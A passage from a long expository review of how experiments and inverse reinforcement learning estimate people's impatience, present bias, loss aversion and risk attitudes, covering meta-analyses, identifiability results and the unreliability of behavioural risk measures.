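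The 184 people in the main experiment nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They undervalued sets in which most boxes held $25 and overvalued sets in which few did, and they made the opposite errors with losses. This fourfold pattern, one of the main findings behind prospect theory, was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payout (r = 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a response to difficulty.

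Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. Simonsohn writes on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers alone can also create the pattern, because random valuations between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 and too little for a 90% chance.

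Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell quickly as people were corrected. Among those who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of individual deviations were in that direction. Both sides can be right about these numbers, because most people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly, and the rest of them tended to err in the same direction.

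Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people to find out why people treat risky and riskless tasks alike. Someone who maximised the average payout would have taken the safe option half the time. With instructions like Oprea's, people took it in 78% of risky tasks and its equivalent in 60% of riskless ones. When the screen also reminded them that the riskless tasks involved no risk, the figures were 76% and 53%. In another experiment, people described each task before choosing. They took the "safe" option in 71% of the riskless tasks they mistook for risky ones and 53% of those they didn't.

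So the caution almost disappears when people realise there is no risk, but remains when there is some. This is good evidence that most caution over small gambles is a response to risk, not to difficult arithmetic. It is less informative about why people overvalue unlikely prizes, a pattern that Bernheim and colleagues did not examine.

### Impatience without any delay

Enke and colleagues applied the mirror design to time. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that had been repeatedly reduced, such as $50 cut by 4% 12 times. That immediate payment is worth about $31 to anyone, however impatient. People valued the reduced payments too low after a few reductions and too high after many, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Implied yearly impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 reductions, compared with 5.6 points for every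 year of real delay, so the decline was 86% as strong without any waiting. How people valued reduced payments also predicted how they valued delayed ones (r = 0.34).

A crude rule of thumb is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose somebody answers halfway between the correct value and $25. They value $50 shrunk once at $36.50 instead of $48, as if the single step shrank it by 27%. They value $50 shrunk 84 times at about $13 instead of $1.62, as if each step shrank it by only 1.6%.

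Two further tests support the same conclusion. Discounting became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as algebraic expressions and set a time limit. In decisions where people were sure of their answer and gave the same one twice, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as large as in the others. Bernheim and colleagues question this use of confidence, because their participants often reported low confidence when they were nearly indifferent or unsure how a gamble would turn out. But their experiments were about risk, and the result with shrunken payments doesn't depend on confidence.

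A person who is making mistakes should also welcome help. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who worried about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

These errors can distort the present bias parameter, β. When Enke and colleagues fitted a quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrunken payments, they got a β of 0.85, although nobody had to wait for anything. They recommend estimating β by offering the same pair of payments twice, once with the earlier payment available today and once with both payments delayed equally, so that the wait between them stays the same. They found that these estimates did not have the same distortion.

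## How much can choices reveal about the preferences behind them?

A modeller who watched the same child choose a million times between one sweet now and two sweets a step later would know almost exactly how often she waits, but might still not know how patient she is. A model's parameters are identifiable if unlimited data on behaviour would single out one set of values. If they aren't, more data of the same kind won't determine them.

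Suppose the child waits 73% of the time and follows the softmax rule. What matters is then the log-odds of waiting, meaning the logarithm of the probability that she waits divided by the probability that she doesn't. If every sweet is worth the same to her, the log-odds are:

b(2γ − 1)

A probability of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, and many pairs of γ and b give that number. A child who slightly prefers waiting and chooses consistently looks the same as one who strongly prefers waiting and chooses carelessly. Here are three children who fit the data equally well, with the probability that each would wait in two other choices:

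| Child | Two sweets, one step away | Three sweets, one step away | Two sweets, two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.55, b = 10 | 73% | 99.8% | 2% |
| γ = 0.6, b = 5 | 73% | 98% | 20% |
| γ = 0.75, b = 2 | 73% | 92% | 56% |

Which of the three is right matters a great deal for the longer wait, but not if the modeller only wants to predict the original choice.

Offering three sweets separates the children, because it gives a second equation, involving b(3γ − 1), for the two unknowns. But this assumes the third sweet is worth as much as each of the others. A child with γ = 0.55 and b = 10 who values the third sweet about half as much as each of the others waits for three sweets 98% of the time, as does the child with γ = 0.6 and b = 5. A child with γ = 0.75 and b = 2 also waits 98% of the time if the third sweet is worth two ordinary ones to them.

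The modeller can estimate γ without knowing the shape of the curve by also offering one sweet now against two or three now. Going from two sweets to three raises the log-odds of choosing the larger number, and the increase when the larger number comes a step later is γ times the increase when all the sweets are immediate. For the child with γ = 0.6 and b = 5, the increases are 3 with the delay and 5 without it, and their ratio is 0.6 whatever the shape of the curve. This works only if she is equally consistent in both kinds of choice. If thinking about a delay makes her more careless, the ratio will understate her patience.

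### Discounting and the value of money

Economists have the same trouble with money. Suppose somebody finds $80 next month as good as $100 a year after that. If the value of money is linear in the amount, the discount factor for the year is 0.8, a discount rate of 25%. If the value is the square root of the amount, the discount factor is √0.8, or about 0.89, and the rate is only 12%. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2015), in *Measuring time preferences*, give the general rule. If an amount x has the value x^α, being indifferent between X sooner and Y later implies a discount factor of (X/Y)^α over the delay. Assuming α = 1 when it is lower therefore makes people look more impatient than they are.

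Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, dealt with this by giving Danish adults two sets of choices. They used choices between gambles to estimate how curved the value of money was, then used choices between payment dates to estimate how much people discounted later payments. Because the participants were generally risk-averse, the estimated discount rates were significantly lower than in earlier studies, and closer to what economists consider reasonable. The correction assumes that the curve that makes people avoid gambles also applies when they compare dates.

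Another method gets the curve from choices over time alone. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, let people divide a budget between an earlier and a later payment instead of choosing one or the other. Suppose each dollar taken early costs P dollars later, and D is the discount factor over the delay. The best division has this ratio of later to earlier money:

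(P × D)^(1/(1 − α))

With D = 0.8, a person splits the money evenly when P is 1.25, whatever the value of α. At P = 1.5, a person with α = 0.5 takes 1.44 times as much later as earlier, while one with α = 0.9 takes about six times as much. A researcher can therefore infer the discounting from the price at which somebody splits the money evenly, and the curvature from how much they shift the split as the price changes.

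Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger gave both kinds of task to 64 students. The gambles implied much more curvature than the budgets did, and therefore different discount rates. Both sets of estimates fitted the choices they came from equally well, but the budget estimates predicted other choices between dates better. That is a good reason to prefer them for savings decisions, but not for gambles, which they were not used to predict. Researchers cannot tell from either method whether a present-biased person is naive or sophisticated.

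### Are attitudes to risk and time the same thing?

Andreoni and Sprenger also tested directly whether one curve can serve both purposes. In the standard model, a person who gets x sooner with probability p₁ and y later with probability p₂ maximises:

p₁u(x) + p₂D u(y)

Halving both probabilities halves the whole sum, so it shouldn't affect how the person divides the money. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012), 80 students each made 84 divisions of 100 tokens between a payment in a week and another four or eight weeks later. In some divisions both payments were certain, and in others each had a 50% chance of arriving, which the experimenters settled with dice as soon as the student had finished. The prediction failed for 85% of the students, and it failed in more than 80% of those students' comparisons.

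The students also favoured whichever payment was certain when the other was not. When neither was certain, they behaved much as the standard model predicts. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that people value certainty for its own sake. That preference could be mistaken for present bias, because a payment today is usually certain and a later one usually isn't. A modeller would then estimate a β below 1 for somebody without present bias.

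Separate dice decided the two payments, however, so splitting the money was also a way to hedge. It cut a student's chance of getting nothing from 50% to 25%. Cheung (2015), one of three comments on the original paper, tested the hedging explanation. The effect fell by half when a single lottery decided both payments, and disappeared when people chose from price lists, which don't allow splitting. Another comment, Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015), showed that probability weighting can explain the original results if people care about the combined risk of the two payments. In a richer experiment, the third, Miao and Zhong (2015), found better support for two separate attitudes, one to risk and one to moving money between dates, than for a preference for certainty.

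*Risk preferences may be time preferences* rejects the original analysis altogether because that analysis treats money as if people spent it on the day they received it. The paper argues that, without this assumption, the students' choices fit the standard model. In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) stand by their conclusions that payment risk can look like present bias and that attitudes to risk can't be used as a proxy for the wish to spread payments over time.

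Cheung's results are hard to explain by a love of certainty alone. The case for separate attitudes to risk and time is stronger, since Cheung, like Miao and Zhong, concludes something close to this. If they are right, estimating the curve from gambles, as Andersen and colleagues did, can correct the discount rate by the wrong amount. A model agent would also need two curves, one on each step's reward and another on the whole return.

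### One policy, any discount factor

These experiments all deal with one decision at a time. The discount factor is even harder to infer in longer problems, where today's action changes tomorrow's situation. The econometrician John Rust showed in the 1990s that data on such decisions are compatible with any discount factor if the rewards are unrestricted.

The reason takes only one line of algebra. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's values under its true γ, and V(s′) the value of the best action in the next state. Pick any other discount factor γ′ and define a new reward:

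R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ′ × (average of V(s′))

An agent with γ′ and R′ has the same values as the first agent, so it behaves identically in every state. In the sweets example, an impatient child with γ = 0.6 values waiting at 1.2. A patient child with γ′ = 0.9 who finds the wait itself boring, with a reward of −0.6, values waiting the same, because −0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.2.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that if a modeller fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random noise and the reward for one reference action, behaviour determines the remaining rewards. To estimate the discount factor as well, the modeller needs something that changes the future without changing the present reward. The number of sweets on offer could do this. With three promised, the impatient child values waiting at 1.8 and the bored one at 2.1, so their behaviour differs. But if the sight of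 three sweets makes waiting more unpleasant for the bored child, subtracting 0.9 from its value instead of 0.6, both children value it at 1.8. The data cannot rule this out, so the modeller has to assume that waiting is equally unpleasant whatever the prize.

### When the discount function is known

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate asked what it can achieve when the agent doesn't discount exponentially. They assumed that the observer knows everything except the reward function. This includes the discount function, the softmax parameter b, how actions change the state, whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute, and the exact probability of every action in every state.

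Softmax depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state changes nothing. For naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only ambiguity. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if their values are related by

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state.

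This sounds harmless, but it isn't when the observer wants to know what the person would do with a different discount function. Write f(R, d) for the behaviour of an agent with reward function R and discount function d. Suppose d₁ and d₂ give different weights to a reward one step away. Then for every R₁ there is some R₂ for which:

f(R₁, d₁) = f(R₂, d₁), but f(R₁, d₂) ≠ f(R₂, d₂)

So the two people behave identically under their current discounting but would behave differently under the discounting they might wish they had. The result holds for all three types of agent, even if the type and b also change between the first comparison and the second. A related theorem covers discount functions that agree about the first step but differ later, although it guarantees the problem only in some environments.

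The gym example from earlier shows how this happens. The naive agent's rewards were −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and +30 for the benefits. With discounting, it valued buying at 1 more than going home, but once inside the gym it valued exercising at 1 less than going home. Now take a second agent who enjoys buying memberships (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. The two differences are the same, so this agent buys and skips the gym exactly as often as the first. If neither discounted the future, the first would gain 13 by buying a membership and exercising, while the second would do best to buy one and go home. A health app meant to help each agent act on its patient preferences should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell from their choices which is which.

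The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions and a task that must end within a fixed number of steps. The more general theorem also requires at least one state that the agent's actions make more or less likely, which nearly every task has. The theorems don't establish how large the difference in behaviour will be, or how plausible the second reward function is. People who enjoy buying memberships and get nothing from exercise may be rare. The proofs treat every reward function as possible, so a modeller who knows something about what people like may be able to rule some out.

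### Preference or bias?

The problem gets worse if the observer doesn't know how the person turns preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this step the planner. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

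Any reward function can be made to fit a person's behaviour. A child who takes the single sweet may like sweets and be impatient. She may want nothing and take the sweet out of fixed habit. Taking a sweet at that moment may be exactly what she wants, and she may be choosing perfectly. Or she may hate taking sweets and always do the opposite of what she wants. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does next. A helper who acts without knowing which explanation is true takes a serious risk, because whatever the helper does, some reward function fits the child's behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

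Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Running any such pair produces the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the silly explanations, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. So the silly explanations are never much longer than the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes hardly any code, so the theory that a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want is always about as simple as the sensible one.

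They also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a shopper's preferences would have to include how much stronger, and why. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is the easiest to doubt. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour works by combining goals with imperfect planning. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the silly ones, but simplicity still wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

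Questioning the restriction to behaviour is more promising. Two planners that produce the same choices may work differently inside, and recordings like those of the dopamine neurons could provide evidence about which one a brain uses. The observer would still have to decide which activity counts as wanting something and which as a mistake.

People judge one another's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what it is reasonable to want and how a reasonable person pursues it. Their result is therefore best read as meaning that modellers must build such assumptions in explicitly. One such assumption is the softmax rule, under which people usually choose what they value more.

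An observer can also try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 by learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Several environments

Observing the same person in a second environment can distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well in the first. If the benefits of exercise come one step later than before, exercising is worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the first gym user, compared with 0 for going home. It is still worth −1 to the second user, who expects no benefit. With b = 1, the first user exercises about 0.2% of the time and the second about 27%.

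In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate credit Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity about rewards in this way for agents that discount exponentially. This approach requires assuming that the person's preferences and consistency stay the same from one environment to the next. It also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit any number of environments.

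### Inferring attitudes to risk

Algorithms can infer attitudes to risk from demonstrations in much the same way as they infer rewards. Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that a person learns by their modified Q-learning rule, which uses a prospect-theory value function. Their algorithm guesses that function's parameters, works out the behaviour they imply, and adjusts them in the direction that reduces the mismatch with the demonstrations. They tried it on a grid world and on a model of passengers deciding whether to accept a ride. The passenger model's rewards and chances of moving between states came from a ride-sharing company's data on prices and travel times.

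A good match to the demonstrations doesn't guarantee the right parameters. For a coin toss between a high prize H and a low prize L, the value q that this learner settles on satisfies

(H − q)/(q − L) = λ^(1/ζ)

where λ is loss aversion and ζ (zeta) is the exponent of the value function. With λ = 2.25 and ζ = 0.88, the toss for 20 or nothing is worth 5.7, as before. With λ = 2.51 and ζ = 1, it is also worth 5.7, and the two learners agree about every other coin toss too. Unlimited data on even gambles would therefore never separate loss aversion from the curve. Uneven odds would, because the first learner values a 10% chance of 20 at 0.63 and the second at 0.85.

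A modeller who can choose the questions should therefore choose ones that tell the candidates apart. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) describes a program that does this. It starts with a list of candidate descriptions of a person, each with a score for how bad every outcome is and a risk measure that mixes the average with CVaR. For decisions over time, each candidate also has a discount factor. After every answer, the program reduces the weight on each candidate according to how bad that answer would be for a person who fit the description. It then looks for a question to which the leading candidates predict different answers.

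A single choice between a 60% chance of losing $50 and a 25% chance of losing $100 can reveal which of two risk measures a person uses. Somebody who cares about the average prefers the $100 gamble, which loses $25 on average instead of $30. Somebody who cares only about the worst 30% of outcomes prefers the $50 gamble, because its worst 30% loses $50 on average and the other's loses $83. The choice couldn't separate these people if both gambles had the same two possible outcomes, such as losing $100 or nothing, because anyone with one of these risk measures would pick the smaller chance of losing.

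Cheng and colleagues prove that any two different candidates imply different answers to at least one question, so asking questions at random will eventually identify the right candidate. In their simulations with 36 candidates, this took up to 5,000 rounds, while designed questions were much faster. That speed is encouraging for robo-advisers, the automated investment services the method is meant for, since no client will answer thousands of questions.

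But the simulated clients always gave the answer that was best for them, and the proof assumes that the true description is on the list. When Cheng and colleagues left it off, the program used the designed questions to settle on the nearest candidate and treated it as correct. In the version with discounting, the client has to reveal a complete policy in each round instead of a single answer. These results also apply only to a finite list of candidates. Cheng and colleagues regard the general question of whether behaviour identifies a risk measure as largely unresolved. Earlier work had answered it only for single-period decisions, under conditions that include the observer already knowing the cost function.

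### Assumptions and people's own statements

A modeller who can't design the environment can still answer some practical questions by using weak assumptions to rule out some explanations. In the gym example, suppose they assume that going home has a reward of 0 and that nobody enjoys buying a membership. The later benefits must then be worth at least 18 to fit the observed behaviour. The exact rewards remain unknown, but under every reward function that remains, a person who didn't discount would exercise.

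Stronger assumptions, such as exponential discounting or a value function of the form x^α, give exact numbers even if the assumptions are false. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger accept that any formula for the value of money will be somewhat wrong, and that different methods will therefore give different estimates. They judge a method by how well it predicts new choices. This test is sensible if the modeller only wants predictions. It is less useful for deciding whether a person is impatient or bored, because both descriptions may predict equally well until the wait becomes more pleasant.

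The remaining option is to ask people what they want. A child can say that she likes sweets but hates waiting, which her choices don't show. But such answers aren't stable enough to settle everything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order changes what people say about their values. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

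Statements are also behaviour, so the modeller needs an assumption to interpret them. If the child says that she likes sweets, this rules out the theory that she hates them and always acts against her own wishes, but only if the modeller assumes that she means what she says.

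## What values for impatience and risk aversion do human experiments give?

A modeller who can't study the people being modelled will usually use published estimates. Economists and psychologists have produced hundreds of them for present bias β, loss aversion λ and attitudes to risk, mostly from experiments in which people choose between stated options. Averages over these studies are now fairly precise. But the estimates vary with the kind of reward, when it is paid and how the task is designed, and they are a poor guide to any one person.

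### Present bias

The convex time budgets described earlier, in which people divide money between two dates, can also measure β. In the earlier example, a person with D = 0.8 and α = 0.5 took 1.44 times as much later as earlier at a price of P = 1.5. That is her choice if both payments lie in the future. If the earlier payment is immediate, β reduces the value of the later one, and the ratio becomes:

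(P × β × D)^(1/(1 − α))

With β = 0.9, the ratio falls from 1.44 to 1.17, which is 0.81 times its earlier value. A researcher who sees this fall can recover β by taking the square root of 0.81. The square root is correct only because α is 0.5, so the researcher still needs to estimate α as before.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. About 77% of the estimates were below 1, which indicates present bias. The average is 0.99 under the assumption that every study measures the same β, which gives the most precise studies most of the weight, and 0.95 under the assumption that the true β differs between studies. The second assumption is more plausible, since β was about 0.98 when people divided money and 0.88 when they divided tedious work.

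Selective reporting may explain some of this present bias. The less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, as one would expect if researchers left imprecise results in the other direction unpublished. Imai and colleagues tried three corrections, all of which left β close to 1 for money. For work, two gave 0.90 and 0.93, but the third gave 0.99, which is almost no present bias.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies, including some that did not use convex budgets. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimates a β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for work lies between that for money and that for rewards such as food. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), by the same authors, gave a corrected β of 0.87 for money from 62 papers,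 so the estimated extra discount on later money fell from 13% to 6% as more studies were included.

### How soon is now?

A delay of a few hours may also affect present bias. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) asked 494 adults from two informal settlements in Nairobi to divide 48 budgets between an earlier and a later date. They sent all payments by mobile phone. One group got its same-day payments at the end of the morning session, and the other got them by six in the evening, at least four hours after the session.

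In the group paid immediately, estimates of β ranged from 0.902 to 0.924. In the evening group, people discounted later payments by less than 1% relative to same-day ones. Distrust probably doesn't explain the difference, because 98% of participants expected both payments to arrive on time. Imai and colleagues also found more present bias in studies that paid people before they left than in those that paid them later the same day.

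A modeller who uses one-day steps will miss this difference, because payments at noon and 6 p.m. fall in the same step and both count as immediate. With one-hour steps, β would apply to the evening payment too. A β measured with truly immediate payments therefore suits a model with short steps.

The change in behaviour behind these estimates was small. People with immediate payment allocated 47.7% of their budgets to the earlier date when that date was today, and 44.9% when it was two or four weeks away.

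Some economists doubt that choices about money can reveal β at all, because somebody who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient she is to spend it. Some students seem to do this. *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets* (Chakraborty, Calford and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the choices of 97 students in Andreoni and Sprenger's original experiment, and 19 of them took the later payment whenever it earned any interest. Their β is estimated as 1 even if they are short-sighted about other things, such as food. But most of the Kenyans with substantial savings sometimes took part of the money early, even though they could have earned more than 100% interest by waiting four weeks.

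For a model of eating or exercise, a β of 0.75 is therefore a better starting point than 0.94, although the evidence for it is thinner. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) found that present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain. The experiment had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with a single β can't reproduce this effect of certainty because, as in the standard model, halving every probability doesn't change its choice.

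### How far β moves an agent

Small differences between the published averages can produce opposite behaviour. The table applies each β to the choice between $1 today and $1.10 tomorrow, with no other discounting. The last column adds softmax noise with b = 10.

| β | Where it comes from | Sum tomorrow as good as $100 today | Choice without noise | Chance of waiting, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
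| 0.75 | Non-monetary rewards, 2025 | $133 | takes $1 | 15% |
| 0.87 | Money, 2021 | $115 | takes $1 | 39% |
| 0.902 | Kenya, lowest estimate | $111 | takes $1 | 48% |
| 0.924 | Kenya, highest estimate | $108 | waits | 54% |
| 0.938 | Money, 2025 | $107 | waits | 58% |
| 0.95 | Convex budgets, all rewards | $105 | waits | 61% |

An agent switches from taking the dollar today to waiting at β = 0.909, which is inside the Kenyan range. Without noise, an agent at the bottom of that range therefore takes the dollar today and one at the top waits. If choices are noisy, the two agents' chances of waiting differ by only six percentage points, so an error in β matters less.

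When a task has a deadline, a small difference in β can make a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a chore takes 10% more effort each day it is left and must be done by the tenth day. A naive agent with β = 0.902 puts it off until the tenth day, when it takes 2.36 times the original effort. An agent with β = 0.924 does it on the first day. In the earlier report-writing task, the cost doubles from the first day to the second, so a naive student puts the report off only if β is below 0.5. Every β in the table is higher than that, so the student writes on day 1. Average present bias is too weak to explain procrastination when waiting a day doubles the cost.

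Spending decisions shift more gradually as β changes. Suppose a person lives off a fixed sum that earns no interest, with logarithmic utility and an ordinary discount factor δ of 0.96 a year. With no present bias (β = 1), she spends 4% of the remaining money each year and still has 44% of the original sum after 20 years. With β = 0.938 she has 42%, and with β = 0.75 she has 34%. A small error in β is therefore tolerable in a model of household savings, although it would make a model of whether people do a chore today badly wrong.

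### Larger sums and losses

People usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues credit Richard Thaler with first observing it in 1981. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Sun and Potters in which larger stakes changed the ordinary discount factor but not β.

Suppose somebody finds $10 now as good as $15 in a year, and $1,000 now as good as $1,100 in a year. If value is proportional to the amount of money, the yearly discount factor is 0.67 for the small sum and 0.91 for the large one. The usual curved value function, x^α, changes these to 0.67^α and 0.91^α, which still differ for every α above 0. One discount factor can fit both answers only if the same percentage increase in money raises value by a larger percentage when the sum is larger, and building this into the value function also changes how the agent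 treats gambles.

Softmax noise can imitate part of the effect. An agent with γ = 0.95 and b = 1 waits for $1.10 instead of taking $1 about 51% of the time, but it waits for $110 instead of taking $100 about 99% of the time, because the difference in value is a hundred times larger. The agent looks much more patient with the larger sum, although γ hasn't changed. But with this noise, raising the sums can only strengthen a preference, so the agent can't usually take the dollar today and also usually wait for the $110.

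Economists and psychologists have also long reported that people discount losses less than gains. Suppose a person finds receiving $100 now as good as receiving $120 in a year, so her yearly discount factor is 0.83. If the same factor applied to losses, she would rather pay $110 in a year than $100 now. If she prefers to pay the $100 now, her discount factor for losses must be above about 0.91. Loss aversion can't explain the difference, because the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies both payments and cancels out.

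A modeller can give the agent one discount factor for gains and another for losses, and have it learn the value of each separately. But the agent may reverse its preferences, even though both discount functions are exponential. Suppose the factors are 0.9 a day for gains and 0.95 a day for losses, and a deal brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 9 on the same day. On that day, the deal is worth 1, so the agent accepts it. Five days earlier, the gain is worth 5.9 and the loss 7.0, so the agent would refuse. This matters for models of exercise or study, where people weigh effort against benefit.

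### Is a person's discounting stable?

Even in a single session, people's patience depends on how the experimenter asks. Some of the students whom Chakraborty and colleagues studied not only divided budgets between early and late payments but also chose between just the two extremes, everything early or everything late. The 36 students who never split a budget contradicted themselves 43 times, choosing one extreme when offered only those two options and the opposite extreme when they could also split the budget. In 34 of these cases, the student was more patient when splitting was allowed. No stable preference can produce such choices, and a modeller who takes γ from one kind of question will mispredict answers to the other. Cheung (2024) concludes in *Time preference* that researchers have no gold standard for measuring time preferences.

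The kind of reward affects individual measures of impatience as well as averages. In a study of 697 low-income Chinese high school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food, but the two were only moderately correlated across students. Both measures still predicted drinking and school performance, so neither is just noise.

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,000 Americans twice, six months apart, using a program that chooses each question based on earlier answers. They report that discounting, measured this way, was about as stable over time as risk aversion and loss aversion, and that the program's measure of loss aversion was more stable than traditional measures of risk aversion. Adaptive questions may therefore give modellers more stable estimates than a fixed list of questions.

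### Loss aversion

Many modellers still set the loss-aversion coefficient λ to 2.25, the median estimated from 25 graduate students in a 1992 study. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) averaged 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. If value is linear in both gains and losses and the agent doesn't distort probabilities, an agent with λ = 1.955 needs a possible gain of about $196 before it will risk losing $100 on a coin toss.

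The estimates behind that mean differ widely. In the working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) report a median of 1.69, well below the mean because a few estimates are very high. They also describe two smaller meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) got 1.49 to 1.73 from consumers' choices between brands. Walasek and colleagues (2018) re-estimated a single model from the raw data of 17 articles and got 1.31, which would lower the necessary gain to $131. The narrow interval around 1.955 is for the average across studies, so it doesn't give the range of λ for a particular task or person.

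Most participants in such experiments have been students, but Chapman and colleagues found that the general public was more willing to take a bet that loses money on average. When offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 28% of students accepted, compared with 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Economists asked to predict these results were about right for the students but expected 30% for the public.

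Using the adaptive questions, the researchers estimated that 47% to 57% of the public were loss tolerant (λ below 1), compared with 16% to 32% of students. The public weren't simply keen on gambling, because only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Loss-tolerant people held more of their assets in stocks and were more likely to have gambled recently.

An agent with λ = 1.955 refuses the $12 bet, and so does any agent with a straight-line value function and λ above 0.83. Adding softmax noise can't produce the 60% acceptance rate, because an agent that values refusing more highly accepts less than half the time, however noisy its choices are. To reproduce that rate, the modeller needs a population of agents with different values of λ, many of them below 1.

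### Do measures of risk-taking agree?

The average λ would be more useful if people who were cautious in one task were also cautious in others. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They used 358 measures of risk preference and data from 579,114 people, whom earlier researchers had questioned at least twice.

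Measures of risk-taking fall into three groups. Some ask people to describe themselves, for instance whether they are generally willing to take risks. Others ask how often people do something risky, such as drinking alcohol. The third group is behavioural tasks, in which people choose between gambles or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

Bagaïni and colleagues first estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for frequency questions and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability varied most among frequency questions, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Behavioural tasks were less reliable than measures of personality, and even of mood and emotion.

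A reliability of 0.25 means that three-quarters of the variation in scores is noise. If a person scores two standard deviations more cautious than average, the best guess is that their underlying caution is only half a standard deviation above average, on the same scale. A modeller who sets η directly from each person's score will therefore make the agents far too different from one another. One test reduces the typical error in guessing a person's true score by only 13%, while a self-description reduces it by 38%.

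If the errors in separate sessions are independent, averaging about five sessions would make a behavioural task as reliable as a self-description. Reaching a reliability of 0.8, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) uses as the standard for a good measure, would take 12 sessions.

The researchers then examined whether different measures rank people in the same order. The average correlation was 0.17, so one measure typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. If scores follow a normal distribution, someone who is more cautious than average on one measure has a 55% chance of being more cautious than average on another. Correlations were highest among self-descriptions (0.41), followed by those among frequency questions (0.21) and behavioural tasks (0.20). Between measures of different types, they were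 about 0.1 or lower. A modeller who estimates η from lotteries therefore learns almost nothing about how much the same person drinks or how they describe themselves.

### No single trait, or poor measurement?

One interpretation is that people have no general attitude to risk, so no single η can describe a person. For example, someone may be careful with money but reckless on a motorbike. The other interpretation is that people do have a general attitude to risk, but the tasks are too noisy to measure it reliably.

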